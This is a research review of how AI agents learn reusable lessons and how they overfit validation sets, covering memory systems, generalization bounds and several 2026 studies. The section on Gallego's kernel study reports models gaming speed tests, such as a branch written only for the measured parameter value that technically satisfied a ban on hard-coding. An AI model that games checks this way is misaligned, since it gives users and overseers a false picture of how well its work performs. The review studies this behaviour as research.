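### Returning to the job behind the lesson

Some agents can't repeat jobs or run experiments. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) leave lessons untested but let the agent look up where each one came from. Their memory system, WikiTrace, has three layers. Each short lesson links to a diagnosis of the run that produced it. The diagnosis describes the decisions that seem to explain why the run succeeded or failed. The lesson and the diagnosis both link to the full trajectory of the run.

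The agent starts a new job with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open the linked record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. In one case from PlanCraft, a benchmark based on crafting items in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

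Lee and colleagues built each memory from 38 to 54 training tasks, about as many as a new agent might have finished. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test each memory on eight sets of other tasks, three times each. Regression here means the share of tasks that the agent usually solved without memory but failed in the new run.

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (repeat runs) |
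| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight sets. Its lead over unlinked lessons is harder to explain, because only the WikiTrace agent received instructions on when to question a lesson. On the three text-based benchmarks, it also did better on runs in which it never opened a linked record, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the group of tasks. The instructions alone may have made it more selective. Testing an agent with those instructions but no links would have separated the two effects.

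Lee and colleagues examined 355 failed runs to find out how memory causes failures. The runs came from five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson or other memory item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 runs, and valid but used outside its scope in 41. WikiTrace had 13 failures of these two kinds, compared with 26 for the same lessons without links. The classification relies on the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be the real cause.

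A link can show whether a lesson describes its source accurately, but not whether the source was a fluke. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the record would only have confirmed the failure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link "does not verify the insight".

The 9.7% in the table also matters for FGSE. An agent with no memory failed nearly one in ten of the tasks it usually solved because its runs vary. At that rate, an agent with a blank lesson would fail at least one of 16 such tasks about 80% of the time, and if each task is run only once, one failure is enough for FGSE to reject a lesson. Tang and colleagues use repeated runs and matched random seeds where they can. Repetition makes the average drop on solved tasks more reliable, but it doesn't help with the cases chosen to break the lesson, because any fall in the average score on those cases counts as a failure, and small falls are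 common when results vary.

### Who builds the cases, and what checks them

FGSE draws its test cases from solved jobs, variations on the job that prompted the lesson, and cases generated by a language model. It favours cases near the edge of the lesson's precondition and cases that look similar but need different behaviour. It finds these using an estimate of where the lesson applies, which can come from a language model. A model that doesn't account for "reschedule" referring to a reminder may write a lesson that is too broad, then fail to generate the case that would expose the error. Old jobs and cases written by people who know the work are less likely to omit that kind of case.

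Even a large test measures failures only on the kinds of cases its builder can produce. Tang and colleagues quantify the gap between test cases and the agent's real work with the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two sources of cases give to the same event. If that distance is 0.1, the true failure rate can be up to 10 percentage points above the one the test supports. Nobody knows the distance for a new deployment, so the calculation is more useful for warning that a test may understate failures than for correcting its result.

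The method of checking results matters as much as the choice of cases. When Tang and colleagues used a language model instead of programs to check results, the share of harmful stored lessons rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, close to the 10.6% they found without any cases chosen to break lessons. Programs can also make mistakes. For example, a lesson to leave out the dollar sign would have passed any test that used the WebArena scorer, which rejected "$0.00".

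A faulty check can also remove a true rule. In an early version of EvoBelief, the agent worked out which soil nutrients a plant needed and set them correctly, but dropped the rule when nothing grew. Growth also required a seed in the soil, and the environment didn't show whether one was there. Partly for this reason, that version completed none of its six tasks. Wang and colleagues changed the method so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough for it to grow. On new tasks, the revised version completed 9 of 12 normal cases and 10 of 12 harder ones.

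FGSE leaves out any case that its check can't score consistently. A booking agent can test a lesson against a database, but an agent that answers complaints has no comparable record of whether a reply was fair. A person would have to judge the replies with and without the lesson, ideally without knowing which was which. Getting 59 clean results for one lesson would mean reading 118 replies.

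## Research agents that overfit less than expected

Researchers who tune their models against the same test set for years seem to overfit it less than theory suggests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks and found that most gains on the old sets carried over. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that do the research themselves. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts at a task against one validation set, and their scores stayed close to those on held-out data.

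The smallest validation set in these experiments had 5,000 items, which may explain why this result differs from the false gains that greedy acceptance produced on selection sets of 16.

### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

The eight datasets included census records, images, film reviews and text for training a language model. On each, an agent called the explorer edited a training script, trained a model, received its validation score and decided what to try next. The explorer could not see the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues later scored the models on a held-out set, and the validation and held-out scores rose together on all eight.

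They suspected that this happens because a successful strategy is short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but usually keeps only a few choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. Agents make this idea testable, because an agent in a new session knows nothing about an earlier one except what its prompt contains.

Each time the explorer reached a new best score, another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, then used the prompt and the training data to train a model, without the explorer's code or any validation data. Any quirks of the validation set that the explorer had exploited could help the reproducer only if they fitted into the prompt.

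With a 32-token prompt, the reproducer matched the explorer's score or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on image datasets, and a 64-token prompt also succeeded at 38 checkpoints. In a closer look at the language model, the strategy had about 30 non-default settings. The results held up with a 16-token prompt but got much worse with an eight-token prompt, which left out the batch size and two details of the network.

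The 5% standard is too loose to show much on two of the datasets. With a blank prompt, reproducers scored 79.2% on the census records and 91.1% on the film reviews. Explorers reached about 82% and 94%, so a blank prompt would have passed on both. The gene-expression dataset is better evidence. Reproducers scored 61.8% there with a blank prompt, explorers reached about 75%, and the 32-token prompts passed at all four checkpoints. That dataset is also synthetic, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it during training. Bertran and colleagues couldn't fully rule out memorisation for the public datasets.

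### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. Its models matched or slightly outperformed those of explorers that saw full scores when tested on held-out data. The useful changes were probably large enough to find without exact scores.

With one-bit feedback, researchers can also calculate how far the validation score could be from the true score. For the five classification datasets, Bertran and colleagues decided in advance to allow at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The 95% margins ranged from about ±0.6 to ±2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. Chance alone would rarely make a finished model's accuracy differ by more than a point between two sets of these sizes, so the largest gap may include a little real overfitting.

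### Why few possible answers limit overfitting

The calculation builds on *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). A validation set gives an unbiased score for a model chosen without using that set. Once people use the scores to decide what to try next, later models depend on the set, and the usual margins of error no longer apply.

Dwork and colleagues limit this dependence by counting. If an agent receives 30 yes/no answers, it can receive at most 2³⁰ different sequences of answers, or about a billion. With the training data and the agent's random choices fixed, each sequence leads to one final model. The agent could therefore end up with at most a billion models, and that list doesn't depend on which items happen to be in the validation set. It is then enough to make the margin so wide that all billion scores are probably within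 it:

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

M is the number of possible models, n is the number of validation items, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the scores falls outside the margin. With a billion models, 10,000 items and δ at 5%, the margin is 3.5 points. For one model chosen in advance, it would be 1.4 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on the logarithm of M.

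Full scores can reveal much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. A competitor submits many lists of random yes/no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. After 400 submissions, the majority answers would score about 57% on a test of 4,000 questions and about 95% on a test of 40, though they would still be guesses on any new question.

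Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this kept the bias small. They also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings barely changed, although there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that test sets often stay reliable when reused because many researchers only check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one, which has much the same effect as the Ladder.

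Dwork and colleagues have a different method, Thresholdout, for checking results from a training set against a held-out set. If the two agree, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If they don't, the analyst receives a number with random noise added. The analyst can then use the held-out set to check a very large number of results, provided few of them are overfitted.

Both methods need a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items sufficient for the Ladder grows roughly as the cube of the required precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

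### The same calculation with 40 jobs

An agent that has finished a few dozen jobs gets no useful guarantee from this theory. The table gives the 95% margin either way, in percentage points:

| Validation items | One model chosen in advance | After 30 one-bit answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 | 55 |
| 400 | 7 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

With 40 jobs, an agent could pick a lesson after 30 yes/no answers and see it succeed 90% of the time when its true success rate is 35%. If at most three of those 30 attempts were improvements, the possible gap between the observed and true rates would shrink from 55 points to about 37, which is still too wide to be useful.

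These margins cover the worst case, and the usual error is smaller. For Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, a similar calculation gives a margin of more than 100 points, but the average inflation was 13 to 20 points. A small set can therefore mislead an agent badly even when the worst case doesn't occur.

Lessons are usually short, like the 32-token prompt, but shortness alone guarantees little protection because there are so many possible short texts. If a token can be any of 100,000 words or word parts, the margin for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points even with 5,000 validation items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because most strings of tokens aren't sensible strategies. But with 40 jobs, keeping the margin below 25 points would limit an agent to choosing among three lessons, all written in advance.

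### When agents could see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to check that their reproduction test could detect it. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise the validation score and gave it the validation examples with their answers. For some datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. They cut one image set from 5,000 items to 200.

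The explorers trained their models on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score at all 38 of those checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

The test would almost certainly have detected this kind of overfitting, because the reproducers had no validation data to train on. The experiment also changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the size of the set at the same time, so it doesn't show how much an agent would overfit 200 items if it saw only the scores.

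An agent that writes lessons from its own jobs is in a similar position to these explorers. It reads each job in full, often with a verdict, so limiting feedback to one bit per attempt wouldn't limit what it learns about those jobs. It might write "orders from this customer need a second invoice", which could be true only of the two jobs that prompted the lesson.

### Faster programs that were slower elsewhere

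Agents can also overfit without seeing the test data or being told to maximise a score at all costs. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. A model rewrote each kernel over 10 to 15 rounds, keeping a new version only if it beat the best so far on speed in a few measured settings, such as three input sizes. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a setting not used in the search.

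The models produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting version on the measured settings. Sixteen of them, or 30%, failed to show a 5% gain on the held-out setting or gave wrong results there. Gallego examined each failure:

| Cause | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured settings and neglected elsewhere | 9 |
| Wrong results on the held-out setting | 2 |
| A method that suited only the measured data | 3 |
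| A real improvement, but the hardware was already at its limit | 2 |

In one cryptography task, every measured setting had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with a fast branch for that case and left a slow one for all other values. The kernel ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but only 0.9 times as fast when d was 3. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values. The kernel technically complied because it read d at runtime and then chose a branch.

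Reading the code would catch that kernel, but not every kernel like it. Another, also by Claude Opus 4.7, was 2.1 times as fast on the measured settings but 0.34 times as fast on the held-out one. It had no special branch, but its new method used too much of the processor's fast memory in the held-out setting. A kernel from the earlier benchmark *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) fell from 2.95 to 0.23 times the original speed.

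The 30% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and it includes the two harmless cases. It leaves out four kernels that passed with branches written specially for the held-out setting, which three task descriptions had revealed by mistake. When Gallego removed this information and reran those tasks, the branches that relied on it disappeared, and one model's kernel fell from 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out setting to 0.68 times. But hiding the setting didn't prevent branches for a 256-bit hash width, which a model can guess because it is a public standard.

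These failures are compatible with the small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found. Bertran and colleagues had thousands of examples of the same kind in their validation and held-out sets, whereas Gallego had only a few settings and deliberately used a different one for the final test. Gallego calculates that, with three settings and ten rounds of one-bit feedback, the 95% margin would be wider than the range of possible scores. Reducing the margin to a tenth of that range would take about 530 settings.

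Compression wouldn't have prevented this overfitting. "Write a fast branch for d = 2" is well under 32 tokens, and a reproducer given that prompt would probably match the gain on the measured settings. A short description protects against overfitting only when the validation set is too large and varied for so few words to capture its quirks. Forty jobs from three customers may be closer to Gallego's three settings than to 40 independent jobs.

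### Pruning rules by length

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to choose which of an agent's rules to keep. After each failed training task, a model compares the agent's run with a correct one and writes an if–then rule. The system keeps the rule as a candidate only if it helps the agent do better on the same task. The system also translates each rule into a short code with a fixed vocabulary, so that wordy phrasing doesn't count against it.

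It then deletes or broadens rules one at a time, as long as each edit reduces a total cost:

cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of failed tasks, k is the number that the rules fix, p is k/n, and α sets the penalty for length. The aim is to keep a rule only if it fixes enough failures to justify its length.

The formula does this only while the rules fix more than half of the failures. With 100 failures, going from 60 fixed to 59 raises the second part of the formula by about 0.4, but going from 40 to 39 lowers it by about as much. Gao and colleagues argue that pruning starts from a set of rules that already works well, which would avoid the problem. That may not be true on ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that take several tool calls to answer. Judging by its test scores, the Llama 3.2 model probably failed about 290 of the 392 training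 tasks, and these failures produced only 72 candidate rules. However, the researchers chose α by the agent's accuracy on the failed tasks, which should have limited any damage.

They tested the rules on new tasks from two tool-use benchmarks, ToolHop and BFCL. Some tasks used tools that never appeared in training.

| Test tasks | No rules | All candidate rules | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random (70 tasks) | 26.5% | 27.6% | 31.1% |
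| ToolHop, new tools (51) | 35.1% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| BFCL, random (175) | 50.1% | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| BFCL, new tools (143) | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.5% |

Accuracy rose at every step, even though pruning removed five of the 72 rules on ToolHop and 30 of the 151 on BFCL. But pruning alone added only between half a task and about three tasks per row, so most of the evidence supports the rules as a whole. When a language model merged the rules without the cost formula, accuracy on the random tasks was 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL, no better than with all the candidate rules.

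One experiment used about as little data as a new agent might have. The system learned just four rules from 90 training tasks, of which the agent probably failed about 40. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.1% on 60 random tasks and from 46.0% to 60.0% on 50 tasks with new tools. The second gain is a net seven tasks. If the rules fixed ten tasks and broke three, useless rules would do at least that well by chance about 5% of the time.

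The result is encouraging, but the rule writer had information that most agents lack in practice. It knew which runs had failed and could compare each with a correct run of the same task. An agent with only its own failed run and its own verdict on that run could write an equally short rule, but it would have much less reason to believe it.
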